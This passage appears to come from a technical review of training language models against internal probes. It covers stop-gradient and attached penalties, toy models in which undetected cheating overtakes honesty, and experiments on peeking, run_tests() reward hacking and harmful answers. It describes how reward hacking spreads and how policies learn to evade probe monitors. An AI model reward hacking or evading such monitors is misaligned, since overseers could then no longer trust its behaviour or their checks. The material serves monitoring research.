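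Detached training may never settle. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, notes that no single stable policy may exist if a small change in the policy can make the rewards jump. A probe that outputs only 0 or 1 could cause such jumps. Training might move the policy towards texts that the probe passes, but the same update could shift the activations so that the probe now flags those texts. Mandal proved that a mixture of the policies visited during training can still approach a weaker kind of stability, in which no small change would increase the expected return under the rewards that those policies induced. The proof is for an algorithm that adjusts the policy separately in every state, which a neural network with shared weights cannot do.

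Treutlein and Hudson point out that a policy gradient would undo the stop-gradient in their forecasting setting, but this result does not carry over to probes. In the forecasting setting, a policy gradient samples many forecasts and compares the scores they actually receive, so the update reflects each forecast's influence on the world. With a probe, the policy samples texts, and the update reflects everything that a text influences, including later activations. But the score also depends on the weights, and every text in a batch comes from the same weights. Training would have to try different sets of weights to find out which ones produce lower scores on the same text.

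### Choosing among trained models

Developers often train from several random seeds, save checkpoints, and test different learning rates and penalty strengths, which gives them many sets of weights to choose from. If they keep the set with the lowest probe score, they select on everything that affects the score, including how the network encodes the concept.

A detached reward does not favour either of two networks that differ only by a rotation of their activations, but a developer who compares their probe scores will choose the one in which cheating no longer points along the probe's direction. Suppose that eight runs behave identically and that their probe scores differ only because of chance rotations like this, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest score will on average be about 0.14 below the mean, even though that run cheats as much as the others. Choosing one run out of eight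 still exerts far less selection pressure than thousands of updates.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that an outer round of selection can restore an incentive that the learning algorithm leaves out. They used population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly overwrites the weights and settings of the worst 20% with copies from the best 20%. In one test, an agent repeatedly chose between defecting, which raised its current reward by half a point, and cooperating, which raised its next reward by a full point. The learning algorithm counted only the current reward, so the agent should have learned to defect. Agents trained without the outer selection almost always did, but agents trained with it in large populations often learned to cooperate.

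This happened even when the outer process compared the learners after every step, so that its time horizon was no longer than theirs. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection acted on a correlation between successive steps. An agent's weights barely change from one step to the next, so an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, and is likely to be receiving the benefit when the agents are compared. The learning algorithm did not credit the earlier cooperation with that benefit, but copying the weights of successful agents preserved whatever had produced it.

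These experiments did not use probes, so they are evidence for the general mechanism but not for its size in language models. Treutlein and Hudson cite them as a warning that a search over training settings can get round a stop-gradient by favouring settings that exploit the blocked effect. Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy that moved learners between copies of the environment so that each one's cooperation benefited another. It worked in the simple tests but not in a simulated news recommender. For probes, developers can take the more direct precaution of choosing among runs by task performance and a separate check of behaviour, without using the probe's score.

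### Byrnes's proposal to separate beliefs from desires

With stop-gradient, the reward can still update the shared weights. In February 2026 Byrnes argued for a design that would prevent this. Byrnes accepts that Yudkowsky's objection to training on interpretability tools applies to language models, but takes the human brain as evidence that it does not apply to every learning system.

Compassion provides the evidence, because people feel distress when they believe a friend is suffering, even if they can't see or hear anything wrong. On Byrnes's account, the brain's innate reward system must therefore respond to activity inside a learned model of the world, much as a reward that includes a probe responds to a policy's activations. If such rewards simply trained people to represent suffering in a form the reward system could not detect, compassion would not last.

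In Byrnes's explanation, the brain stores beliefs and desires in different places and updates them differently. Beliefs change when predictions turn out wrong. Desires, which Byrnes models as a function that scores each thought or plan, change in response to reward. Byrnes says "the loop doesn't close" because the reward system computes reward from the beliefs, but that reward directly updates only the desires.

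Every bracket in the formula for fixed texts is zero if the reward cannot update any weight that affects the probe's score. In the example with two texts, this means training only u. The updates push u from 1 to below zero. The penalised text becomes steadily rarer, but its score stays at 0.5, so the probe continues to work. Training w, either alone or with u, ended with the probe reading zero on both texts.

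Byrnes added in a correction on 13 February that, even with this separation, the reward reinforces a deceptive plan that happens not to trigger the probe. This is the text route with plans in place of texts, and it requires no change in how the system represents anything.

Byrnes still considers the design much less obviously doomed than training a language model against a probe. The system's learned beliefs are interconnected and have to keep predicting the world, and the reward cannot change them directly. With shared weights it can, because the same update that favours a plan can also change how the network represents the plan.

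Byrnes acknowledges that the barrier has gaps even in people. What people want affects what they pay attention to, which affects what they learn and which reactions they have. Byrnes suggests that many autistic adults, who find the innate reaction to eye contact overwhelming, unconsciously learn to direct their attention in ways that avoid it. They may then know that someone is angry without that knowledge triggering their reward system or the immediate reaction that other people have.

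Language models have no comparable division, because the same weights both represent the situation and determine what to write. Gradient routing, which restricts an update to chosen weights, could impose one. Developers could let the probe's reward update only weights that carry something like desires, but it is unclear whether a trained language model has such weights, or whether one could build a model that does without making it less capable. A cruder method would be to freeze every layer up to the one the probe reads. The score of any fixed text would then stay constant, but those layers could no longer learn from the task reward either.

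## When the indirect pressure is strong enough to matter

Training on a detached score from a live probe favours text that scores well and can also shift activations on other text through shared weights. In 2026, contributors to the forum LessWrong disagreed about whether these effects are large enough to worry about.

*No, detached linear probes won't save us* argues that moving a probe's score from the loss into the reward only slows the damage, and gives two reasons to doubt that the delay is enough. First, if training removes flagged lies slowly, the policy has more time to come across lies that the probe misses. Second, reinforcement learning would find such a lie even if it appeared in only one sample in 10,000. An untrained model would not produce a trained model's best mathematical results in 10,000 attempts, so training evidently reaches behaviour much rarer than one in 10,000. The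 post also suggests that the experiments with reassuring results probably used too little training.

One reply is that the process differs in kind, because it optimises the policy and affects the internal representations only indirectly. According to the post, however, the policy is the neural network, and its representations are as much a part of it as anything else.

Nanda left the size of the effect open. In the discussion under *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, one commenter guesses that using a probe's output as a reward would do more harm than backpropagating through the probe. The commenter reasons that a gradient through one probe would probably break only that probe, whereas a policy that learned to avoid it through reinforcement learning might avoid others too. Nanda is less concerned about the reward, though he thinks it could still break the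 probe, and he would rather run experiments than argue about how easily this happens.

### Where the two sides agree

The claim that reinforcement learning is "only slower" is most accurate for text, because with a frozen reader there is no fixed-text term for stop-gradient to remove. If the policy sometimes writes a lie that the probe misses, and the lie gets more reward than honesty, training will favour it. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) notes that text monitors generally become less reliable when their verdicts enter the reward. This includes monitors that read a model's written reasoning, even though nothing is backpropagated through them.

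With a live reader, the claim is wrong if it means that both methods reach the same result. In the earlier peeking example, detached training did not settle at the point that maximises the average reward. Unlike a detached penalty, an attached one also rewards rotating the activations away from the probe. Even according to the post, the two kinds of optimisation can reach very different maxima. The post's point about slow removal is also weak, because an attached gradient can quickly lower the score of a lie without making the policy lie less.

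But an indirect effect on the activations need not be a small one. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a formula that measures it. Compare the policy before and after an update. For each text, let ω be its new probability divided by its old one, s its old score and Δs the change in its score. Averaging over the old policy's samples, the new average score is E[ω(s + Δs)]. Since the new probabilities add up to 1, E[ω] = 1, and subtracting the old average E[s] gives:

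change in average score = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average of a trait changes between generations. It splits the change into two parts, and a detached update can produce both. The covariance, which Soubki and colleagues call selection, comes from writing some texts more often and others less. The remainder, which they call transmission, comes from the same texts getting new scores.

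In the earlier example with one trainable weight and u = 1, the first update lowered the average score from 0.231 to 0.198. Selection accounts for 0.016 of this fall and transmission for 0.017, so the indirect effect was about as large as the direct one. The ratio may be different in a language model.

Soubki and colleagues tested the selection part on real activations. They trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base with GRPO on school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. They tracked 15 features of its layer 12 activations, which they found with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many simpler components. They trained only the layers above layer 12, so the feature scores for any given text could not change and transmission was zero. Features initially associated with correct answers generally grew stronger, while those associated with wrong answers generally grew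 weaker. Most of the change came within the first three to five of 20 updates. The selection formula's predictions for each update correlated at 0.98 with the measured changes.

A change in what the policy writes can therefore move the average reading of an internal feature within a few updates, even when the reward does not include that feature. The experiment removed transmission by design, so it cannot be used to estimate how much activations on fixed text would change in an ordinary run.

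Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, has a similar aim. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It argues for measurement on the grounds that discussion of how traits spread currently relies mostly on qualitative arguments. The LessWrong dispute is an example. Even a very small calculation shows some of the quantities that such arguments leave out.

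### A rare text that earns more

Suppose that a policy can answer a prompt honestly, cheat and get flagged by the probe, or cheat without a flag. An honest answer earns a reward of 0.6. Cheating earns 0.9, but a flag subtracts 0.9. At the start, the policy gives these three kinds of answer 50%, 49% and 1% of the time, respectively. The scores of these texts never change, so the example covers only the text route.

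In an idealised form of selection, each text's log-probability rises at a rate equal to its advantage. After training for a time t, its probability is proportional to:

(starting probability) × exp(reward × t)

| | Reward | t = 0 | t = 5 | t = 13 | t = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.6 | 50% | 88% | 50% | 11% |
| Flagged cheating | 0 | 49% | 4% | 0.02% | under 0.01% |
| Unflagged cheating | 0.9 | 1% | 8% | 50% | 89% |

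The odds of unflagged cheating against honesty start at 0.01/0.50 = 0.02 and grow as 0.02 × exp(0.3t), where 0.3 is the gap between the two rewards. The two become equally likely at t = ln 50 / 0.3 ≈ 13. The number of updates this takes depends on the learning rate. If each update raises a text's log-probability by 0.05 times its advantage, it takes about 260 updates.

Total cheating falls from 50% to about 12% near t = 5 and then rises, while the share of flagged answers falls throughout. A developer who tracks only the flags would see steady improvement while the policy went from mostly honest to mostly cheating. An experiment that stopped at t = 5 would make the probe look successful.

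Raising the penalty for a flag does not help against cheating that the probe misses completely, because that cheating is never penalized. It does help if the penalty is proportional to the probe's score and unflagged cheating scores slightly higher than honest text. If the difference in score is 0.1, a penalty of more than 3 per unit of score would outweigh cheating's 0.3 advantage in reward. So a probe can be useful in training even when it scores cheating only slightly above honesty, as long as no cheating text scores as low as honest text.

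### How often the policy writes it

Rarity gives little protection under idealised selection. If unflagged cheating started at one in 10,000 instead of one in 100, it would become more common than honesty at t ≈ 28 instead of 13. Each further tenfold reduction adds only ln 10 / 0.3 ≈ 8 to t. This supports the argument that one missed lie in 10,000 is too many.

The policy also has to write the text at least once. In a run of 360 updates, each with 16 prompts and 32 samples per prompt, a policy that cheated without being detected in one sample in 10,000 would do so about 18 times. At one in 100 million, it probably never would. Soubki and colleagues make the same point with a simulated policy that chooses among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. A trait correlated with high reward became more common even though the reward did not depend on it, but this could not happen if none of the actions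 displayed the trait.

Rarity matters much more under a more ordinary form of the update, in which the policy stores one adjustable logit for each of the three texts and follows the plain policy gradient. On average, each logit then moves by the text's advantage times its probability, because the policy seldom samples a rare text and so seldom reinforces it. The average reward at the start is 0.309, so honesty has an advantage of 0.291 and unflagged cheating has an advantage of 0.591. With a learning rate of 1, the honest logit initially rises at a rate of 0.50 × 0.291 = 0.146, while the logit for unflagged cheating rises at only 0.01 × 0.591 = 0.006.

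Honesty therefore becomes more common than unflagged cheating at first, even though unflagged cheating earns more. The share of unflagged cheating falls to about 0.15% before it recovers, and it overtakes honesty only at t ≈ 2,500. If unflagged cheating started ten times rarer, it would take roughly a hundred times longer to overtake honesty. The same rewards and starting probabilities can thus justify either side's expectations, depending on how the update treats rare samples. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also studies how a policy's starting probabilities affect training, and lists "rich-get-richer dynamics" among the effects.

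Language models don't exactly fit either version. They have no separate logit for each text, so reinforcing common texts can also make a rare text more likely if it shares their phrases or habits. GRPO also gives extra weight to rare successes. Suppose 31 answers in a group of 32 are honest and get a reward of 0.6, and one is an undetected cheat with a reward of 0.9. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards gives the cheat an advantage of about 5.6 and each honest answer one of −0.18. The cheat would get the same advantage if its reward were only 0.61.

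The pressure also depends on whether one trick works on many prompts. A lie that gets past the probe because of a detail in one puzzle is reinforced only when that puzzle comes up, while a bland opening sentence that lowers the probe's score on every task can be reinforced on all of them. *Physics of RL* reports a related result in a toy model. Reward-seeking, meaning reasoning about how to earn reward, can start out less likely than behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning and still dominate after training if the training is more diverse. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line when initial likelihood and training diversity are both on logarithmic scales. By analogy, a probe used across a wide range of tasks may face more pressure from general tricks than a single-task experiment would suggest, but the model does not include probes.

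### Whether honesty pays, and what the KL penalty holds back

Unflagged cheating gains on honesty only because it earns more reward. If honest answers also earned 0.9, the odds of unflagged cheating to honest answers would stay at 0.02 under idealised selection, however long training lasted. If honest answers earned only 0.1, unflagged cheating would overtake them at t ≈ 5. Nanda argues more generally that training tends to take the path of least resistance. The probe has to be very robust if defeating it is the only way to do a task well, but when a good alternative exists, it only has to be harder to defeat than the alternative is to adopt.

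An experiment by Soubki and colleagues on sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's opinion, suggests how strongly the spread of a shortcut can depend on the reward it brings. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for 100 updates on four-option arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user, and rewarded only correct answers. When training hints were right at least half the time, the models ended up following almost every wrong hint in a separate test. When the hints were right 25% of the time, which is chance level, or 10% of the time, a wrong hint had almost no effect by the end of training. The model and the reward rule were the same in every case, and only the usefulness of following the hint differed. The experiment didn't involve a probe, but cheating that a probe doesn't flag is also a shortcut whose spread depends on how much reward it brings.

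A KL penalty limits how far such a shortcut can spread. If the starting policy is the reference and β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy gives each text a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β). This is the idealised formula with t replaced by 1/β, so the penalty acts like a limit on training time. The final odds of unflagged cheating against honesty are:

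0.02 × exp(0.3/β)

The odds of unflagged cheating relative to honesty are 0.054 at β = 0.3, so honesty remains much more common. They rise to about 8 at β = 0.05, where unflagged cheating outnumbers honesty. The two are equally likely at β = 0.3 / ln 50 ≈ 0.077.

A strong KL penalty also preserves flagged cheating that the developer wants to remove. At β = 0.3, the final policy is honest 84% of the time, cheats with a flag 11% of the time, and cheats without one 5% of the time. Doubling the probe penalty to 1.8 cuts flagged cheating to 0.6% and raises honesty to 94%, while unflagged cheating stays at about 5%. In this example, a developer can limit unflagged cheating with a strong KL penalty and remove flagged cheating with a strong probe penalty.

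This protection depends on the cheating being unlikely under the reference model. If unflagged cheating started at 10% and honesty at 50%, the final odds at β = 0.3 would be 0.54 instead of 0.054. The KL penalty also applies only to what the policy writes, so it does not penalize rotating the activations.

### Longer training and refitted probes

More updates make a rare, high-reward text more likely only while the other conditions hold. With the KL penalty at β = 0.3, even unlimited training leaves unflagged cheating at 5%. Without the penalty, stopping early has a similar effect. But the developer would need a separate check on behaviour to know when to stop, because the flags keep falling after the cheating has started to rise.

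Developers could also refit the probe during training. If a new probe at t = 13 flagged the cheating that the old one missed, the reward for that cheating would fall to zero and honesty would recover. But training would then favour any cheating that the new probe missed. Nanda worries more about this arrangement than about training against a fixed probe, because repeated refitting puts pressure on the model to evade probes in general. With a fixed probe, the pressure is to evade one way of reading the model, and a new probe may still work afterwards.

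One commenter objects that the first move is no reason to stop refitting, because a representation that has moved once may move again and still be readable. This is right about a single move, but many rounds of refitting still add pressure. When the score is detached, the danger also depends on how much of that pressure reaches the representation in each round.

### How the reward combines token scores

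A probe gives a score at every token, and the reward has to combine these scores into one number. The method of combining them affects how many texts count as unflagged.

Suppose an answer of 100 tokens contains one forbidden file call, which scores 0.9, while every other token scores 0.1. Every token in an honest answer scores 0.1. If the reward uses the average, the cheating answer scores 0.108 and the honest one 0.1. Adding 900 tokens of harmless filler lowers the cheating answer's score to 0.1008. The policy can almost erase the difference without changing the forbidden call or the activations that produced it.

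Summing the token scores stops the policy from using filler to lower the penalty, because every extra token with a positive score adds to it. But a sum also penalises long honest answers, so the policy may learn to write less whether or not it cheats. If the probe gives negative scores to harmless text, as a linear probe can, filler lowers the penalty again. Scoring only the last token has a different weakness, since the policy may only need to end its answer in a way that gets a low score.

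With the maximum, the file call keeps the score at 0.9 however much filler follows it. Unflagged cheating then requires earlier text that changes the activations at the call itself, or another way of doing the forbidden thing. Texts of either kind are probably rarer than padded ones, so the maximum can make the starting probability of unflagged cheating much smaller.

However, taking the maximum score makes false alarms more common in long answers. If each harmless token has a one in 1,000 chance of scoring above 0.9, an honest answer of 100 tokens has about a 10% chance of triggering a false alarm, and one of 1,000 tokens has about a 63% chance. Penalties for these false alarms lower the average reward for honest answers, which increases the advantage of undetected cheating.

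## Experiments comparing attached, detached and frozen scores

On Countdown, Fel and colleagues trained for 150 updates of 512 games each and ran every arrangement with three random seeds. For comparison, they trained policies on the task reward alone, with a penalty along a random direction, and with a filter that, before computing the advantages, discarded every game with peeking.

### Peeking on Countdown and on chess puzzles

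With the task reward alone, the share of games with peeking rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. Penalizing a random direction gave the same result, so adding noise to the reward does not stop peeking. Every penalty along a fitted direction suppressed peeking within about ten updates, whether the score was attached, detached or frozen. By the end of training, these policies solved 96–98% of games honestly.

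The filter succeeded in only one of three seeds. A discarded game has no effect on the update, but a penalised game can have a negative advantage, which makes peeking less likely.

Countdown is an easy test for a probe penalty because a policy can earn the same full reward whether or not it peeks. Under idealised selection, even peeking that the probe missed would therefore not become more common relative to honest play. The experiment shows that a probe can steer a policy between two strategies with equal reward, which is easier than suppressing a strategy that earns more reward.

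Fel and colleagues then tested the trained policies on 512 chess puzzles without training them further. A file called best_move.txt contained the solution, and the prompt told the model not to open it. The untrained model opened the file in 30% of puzzles and solved 26% without opening it. After training on Countdown's task reward alone, the model opened the file in 99% of puzzles and solved 1% without opening it. None of the policies trained with a probe penalty opened the file in more than 0.4% of puzzles.

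Policies trained against their own activations solved 48–60% of the chess puzzles honestly, while the policy with the frozen reader solved 71%. The frozen reader was a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B, so the policy's lead may come from the reader's size rather than its fixed weights.

### The original probe after training

To test whether the probe still worked as a monitor, Fel and colleagues used held-out games played by the untrained model. At every tenth update, they ran the text of these games through the policy and applied the original probe. The text never changed, so any change in the probe's accuracy came from the policy's activations.

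Balanced accuracy is the average of the probe's accuracy on forbidden calls and its accuracy on permitted ones, so guessing gives 0.5. With the score attached, the original probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 by update 150. In the other variants, it was still 0.87–0.90. A refitted probe reached 0.97–0.98 at every checkpoint, so forbidden calls remained easy to recognise in the activations, even for the policy on which the original probe had fallen close to chance.

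That policy had stopped peeking too, so the broken probe was not hiding any cheating. The damage probably continued after the peeking ended because the penalty was still being applied. Fel and colleagues standardise the scores within each group, so some games score above average even if none contains a forbidden call. Whenever the task rewards in a group differ, gradient keeps flowing through an attached score into the activations.

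The loss of about 0.1 in the other variants is harder to explain. Training on a task reward alone can also change a probe's scores on fixed text, so the natural control is the policy trained without a penalty. Fel and colleagues give a single range for the other variants together, so it is unclear how much of the loss a detached penalty caused. The frozen reader is a partial control because its reward never depended on the policy's activations. The original probe still lost about as much accuracy on the policy trained with it as on the others, so a loss of this size does not require a live reader.

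Some of the loss may also be easy to repair, because balanced accuracy depends on a fixed cut-off between forbidden and permitted calls. If training lowered every score by the same amount, some forbidden calls would drop below the cut-off while still scoring higher than the permitted ones. A new cut-off would then restore the probe's accuracy.

Fel and colleagues also compared the direction of each refitted probe with that of the original. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. By update 150 it was 0.53 (a rotation of about 58°) for the policy with the attached score and 0.65–0.75 (41–49°) for the others. The average activation changed much less, with cosines of 0.91–0.97 for all policies. The probe direction and average activation both changed least with the frozen reader and the detached probe on the live policy. In these runs, reading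 a detached score from the live policy therefore had no obvious disadvantage compared with reading a frozen model.

### Training against harmful answers

Fel and colleagues also trained models to stop giving harmful answers, this time with the internal score as the entire reward. They used Mistral-7B-Instruct and an "abliterated" Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a version modified to stop it refusing requests. Training lasted 50 updates of 32 harmful prompts each, with one seed per setting. A KL penalty kept the policy's output close to that of a teacher model.

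The loss for the attached score comes from Libon and colleagues (2026). At each token of an answer, it is max(0, 1 + z), where z is the probe's harmfulness score. The loss is zero when z is below −1 and otherwise rises one for one with z. Backpropagation carries its gradient from layer 19 back into the policy's weights. After every update, the method refits the probe to the changed policy.

The detached score used the difference between the average activations of harmful and safe answers. Each token's penalty was a discounted sum of the scores from that token onwards, so the update made a token less likely if harmful text tended to follow it. The activations came from either the live policy, with the difference recalculated after every update, or a frozen copy of the policy from before training. Both models had the same number of weights, so this comparison is fairer than the one on Countdown.

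For each method, Fel and colleagues selected the checkpoint with the least harmful answers among those that kept 95% of the original model's general usefulness and answered at least 80% of a set of safe prompts. An automatic grader rated harmfulness from 0 to 1. The table gives its ratings on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests not used in the selection. It also gives the original probe's AUROC on 1,000 fixed answers, which is the probability that the probe scores a random harmful answer above a random safe one.

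| Model and training | Harmfulness | Safe prompts answered (used for selection) | Safe prompts answered (held out) | Original probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, untrained | 0.73 | 98% | 91% | 0.87 |
| Mistral, attached probe loss | 0.21 | 98% | 91% | 0.64 |
| Mistral, detached live reader | 0.01 | 80% | 72% | 0.84 |
| Mistral, frozen reader | 0.01 | 80% | 67% | 0.84 |
| Llama, untrained | 0.72 | 98% | 89% | 0.87 |
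| Llama, attached probe loss | 0.30 | 90% | 86% | 0.52 |
| Llama, detached live reader | 0.02 | 80% | 73% | 0.85 |
| Llama, frozen reader | 0.03 | 86% | 81% | 0.85 |

The live and frozen readers tie on the original probe's AUROC in both models. This is the paper's most direct evidence on whether a frozen copy adds protection to a detached score, and it added none measurable with the probe over 50 updates.

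The attached and detached methods in the table also differ in how they find the direction and how they turn scores into updates. Fel and colleagues therefore ran the same kind of probe with attached and detached scores. When gradients passed through the probe, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.58–0.64 within 50 updates, whether they refitted the training probe or kept it fixed. When they used the probe's score only as a reward, the AUROC stayed at 0.84–0.86. It was 0.87 in a run without a penalty for harm, so the detached penalty lowered the AUROC by at most about 0.03. A refitted probe reached 0.84–0.86 even after attached training.

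Attaching the score also made a fixed probe worse at reducing harm. After 50 updates with the score attached, harmfulness on a benchmark of harmful requests was still 0.53–0.62, down from about 0.7. Training had made the probe unreliable while most of the harmful behaviour remained. The same probe lowered harmfulness quickly when its score was used only as a reward. Stop-gradient therefore did more than slow the optimisation, because without the activation route, training had to change the answers.

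With the penalty strength that Libon and colleagues recommend, refitting the attached probe after every update reduced harmfulness to 0.05–0.07, but the models then answered only 36–52% of the safe prompts. The attached rows in the table come from checkpoints that met the 80% requirement, so they show more harm and fewer refusals.

### Adding only the attached term

In another control, Fel and colleagues started with a loss that a frozen copy computed from the policy's output. Its gradient reached the policy through the token probabilities, not through the policy's activations at the reader. They then added the hinge loss from a fixed probe on the policy's own activations and changed nothing else. The original probe's AUROC dropped by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74.

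This matches the derivation, in which stop-gradient removes this kind of term. The added loss also increases the total pressure against harmful answers, so the control does not hold training strength constant. But the AUROC stayed at 0.81–0.86 with the frozen reward at every strength Fel and colleagues tried, so stronger training is unlikely to explain the drop.

When gradients passed through the probe at layer 19, original probes at other layers also lost accuracy, from about layer 6 onwards. Backpropagation from layer 19 changes the layers below it, which changes the inputs to the layers above 19. A developer who trains on an attached probe at one layer and keeps a spare at another may find that both have stopped working.

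Drift alone did not reliably predict whether the probe still worked. The difference of means for harmfulness rotated by up to 62° on Mistral when gradients passed through the probe. It also rotated by about 50° with the frozen reader, but the original probe's AUROC stayed at 0.84. This can happen if the difference grows as it rotates. Suppose harmful and safe answers initially differ by 2 units along the probe's direction. If training rotates the difference by 50° and lengthens it to 3.1 units, the gap along the original direction is still 3.1 × cos 50° ≈ 2 units. The probe then separates the two groups as well as before, provided the spread within each group has not grown.

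### The cost in refused safe prompts

Policies trained with the frozen reader refused 14–20% of the safe prompts used for selection, compared with 2–10% for policies trained with the attached probe loss. The frozen-reader policies refused 33% of held-out safe prompts on Mistral and 19% on Llama, up from 9% and 11% before training.

The reward makes this outcome likely. All the training prompts were harmful, and refusals score low for harm, so only the KL penalty discouraged the policy from refusing everything. The selection rule also favoured checkpoints close to its limit, because it picked the least harmful checkpoint that still answered at least 80% of safe prompts. Three of the four detached or frozen policies in the table answered exactly 80%.

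Fel and colleagues also tried two methods that trained models on a text grader's verdicts, and the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.86–0.87. These models refused fewer safe prompts than the ones trained with a detached or frozen reader, but they gave more harmful answers, especially when the evaluators began the answer with a few compliant words.

### Short runs and an interested author

Fifty updates are enough to show how quickly an attached gradient can damage a probe, but too few to rule out slower damage from a detached score. In the idealised example where cheating starts at one in 100, it took about 260 updates to overtake honesty, which is also more than Countdown's 150. Fel and colleagues extended some harmlessness runs to between 400 and 1,000 updates, and the policies' answers became much worse even with a frozen reader.

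The gap between attached and detached scores recurs across many settings, so an unlucky seed is an unlikely explanation, even though Fel and colleagues ran only one seed per setting. Over all the penalty strengths they tried on both models, the original probe ended at 0.52–0.74 with the attached loss and at 0.81–0.86 with the frozen reward, and these ranges do not overlap. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between the live and frozen readers could easily be noise.

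Fel and colleagues work at Goodfire, which develops methods for training on model internals and has an interest in showing that those methods are safe. The detached reward in these experiments follows Goodfire's own method. Fel and colleagues tuned the strength, the number of samples per prompt and the discount for the detached reward, but only the strength for the attached loss. The wider search gave the detached reward more chances to produce a good checkpoint, so the comparison of harmfulness may be biased in its favor.

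Tuning is a less plausible explanation for the probe's accuracy, because the gap appears at every strength and the control results match the derivation. Fel and colleagues also released their code and reported the extra refusals. The commercial interest is a better reason to doubt how broadly the claim applies, because they chose the tasks and stopping points on which they found that concepts "largely remain monitorable".

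### Preference training on probe scores

Wehner and Fritz trained Gemma-3-1B against a probe for toxic language in two ways. In the first, they fine-tuned the model on toxic internet comments and added the probe's toxicity estimate to the loss, with gradients passing through the fixed probe. In the second, the original model wrote five replies to each comment, and the probe scored them. They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred text more likely relative to rejected text, using the lowest-scoring reply as the preferred example and the highest-scoring reply as the rejected one.

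Wehner and Fritz's preference method is close to a frozen reader, though they do not describe it that way. The probe computed all the scores from the untrained model's activations before DPO began, and no gradient passed through the probe.

After fine-tuning with the attached score, the training probes had an AUROC of 0.942–0.958, compared with 0.974 after the same fine-tuning without the penalty. After preference training, the AUROC was 0.977 with one probe and 0.987 with an average of ten. The differences are in the same direction as those of Fel and colleagues but much smaller. The attached penalty also had little effect on behaviour. Fine-tuning on the comments raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it, a difference of three replies on a test of 100 prompts.

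Preference training reduced toxic replies from 23% to 14–15%. Wehner and Fritz suggest that it preserved the probe because keeping the relevant features helped the model tell preferred replies from rejected ones, as the training required. A simpler explanation is that DPO differentiates only the probabilities of the replies, so it never directly optimized the probe's score.

A further result is reason for caution about either explanation. When a text classifier ranked the replies and training used no probe, even refitted probes reached an AUROC of only 0.770. The probes read activations as the model generates a reply, so the text changes along with the weights, and the better-trained models produce few toxic replies on which to fit or test a probe. With one seed, it is unclear how much of the drop is noise.

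### Three seeds on a coding task

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, tested a detached probe penalty on a task where cheating gets a higher reward than solving the problem honestly. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems. The prompt included the name of the function that would evaluate the solution, run_tests(). If the model writes its own function with that name, the new function replaces the real one, and any solution can pass. Before training, the model did this, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers. With no penalty, the model learned to cheat within about 80–100 updates in every run, and the trained models cheated on 79% of test problems.

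Three 200-update runs used a probe fitted to the untrained model's activations on cheating and honest solutions from held-out problems. When the probe flagged an answer, the penalty cancelled the whole reward for a correct solution. The probe classified only about 80% of answers correctly during training, but cheating never took hold. The policy produced at most three cheating answers in any run.

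None of the three runs with the probe penalty learned to cheat, compared with one of three runs with a simulated monitor that knew the true labels but gave the wrong one 10% of the time. *Steering RL Training* suggests that the probe may have picked up early signs of cheating. But the results differ by only one run, and a penalty that failed in half of all runs would still succeed three times in a row one time in eight.

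A minority of runs with imperfect monitors showed signs of evasion. The monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points over training in runs that learned to cheat, but changed little in the others. In one run with a language-model judge, answers grew unusually long, and the judge was less accurate on long answers. The post also describes a run in which the model cheated despite a probe penalty and began writing more superfluous comments and misleading explanations of the code. This conflicts with the post's main results, which list no such run.

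### Ten seeds and twice as many updates

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found much weaker protection in a later paper, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained the same model on a version of the same task for 400 updates, with ten seeds per setting. The probe read the live policy, and its score was detached. In most runs with the standard probe penalty, the model still learned to cheat, and the trained models solved slightly fewer problems than the untrained one.

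This time Wong and colleagues used a different probe, which they had fitted to examples of deception from other datasets. On this task it caught 51% of cheating answers and wrongly flagged about 10% of honest ones. A calculation suggests that such a penalty was too weak from the start. An answer earns 0.5 if the code compiles and 3 more if it passes the tests, and a flag subtracts 3. Cheating would therefore earn 3.5 − 0.51 × 3 ≈ 2.0 on average. Wong and colleagues estimate that about 35% of honest attempts succeed around the time cheating breaks out, so an honest attempt would earn 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 ≈ 1.25. The probe would have to catch about 75% of cheating answers for honest attempts to earn as much on average.

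On Countdown, by contrast, the honest strategy earned full reward and the probe started with a balanced accuracy of 0.98. Wong and colleagues varied how often honest attempts succeed by using easier problems. Without a monitor, all runs on the hard problems learned to cheat, but only 60% of those on the easy problems did. They also tried a probe fitted to cheating answers from earlier runs on the task, and it suppressed cheating, as the task-specific probe in the 2025 post had.

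Stronger penalties suppressed cheating more often but also caused some runs to collapse into useless answers. This happened in 40% of runs when the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had twice the weight of the correctness reward. Some of these answers were programs that only printed a greeting. They earned almost nothing for correctness, but their low probe scores kept the penalty small.

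Wong and colleagues also found a shift in the activations. They ran the same answers through the trained and untrained models and compared the probe's scores, which range from 0 to 1. With the standard penalty, the trained model's scores were 0.24 lower on average (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.37). The policy first learned to write cheating answers that the probe missed, and its activations shifted only after cheating had become common. They conclude that reward alone can teach a model to move its representations away from a probe.

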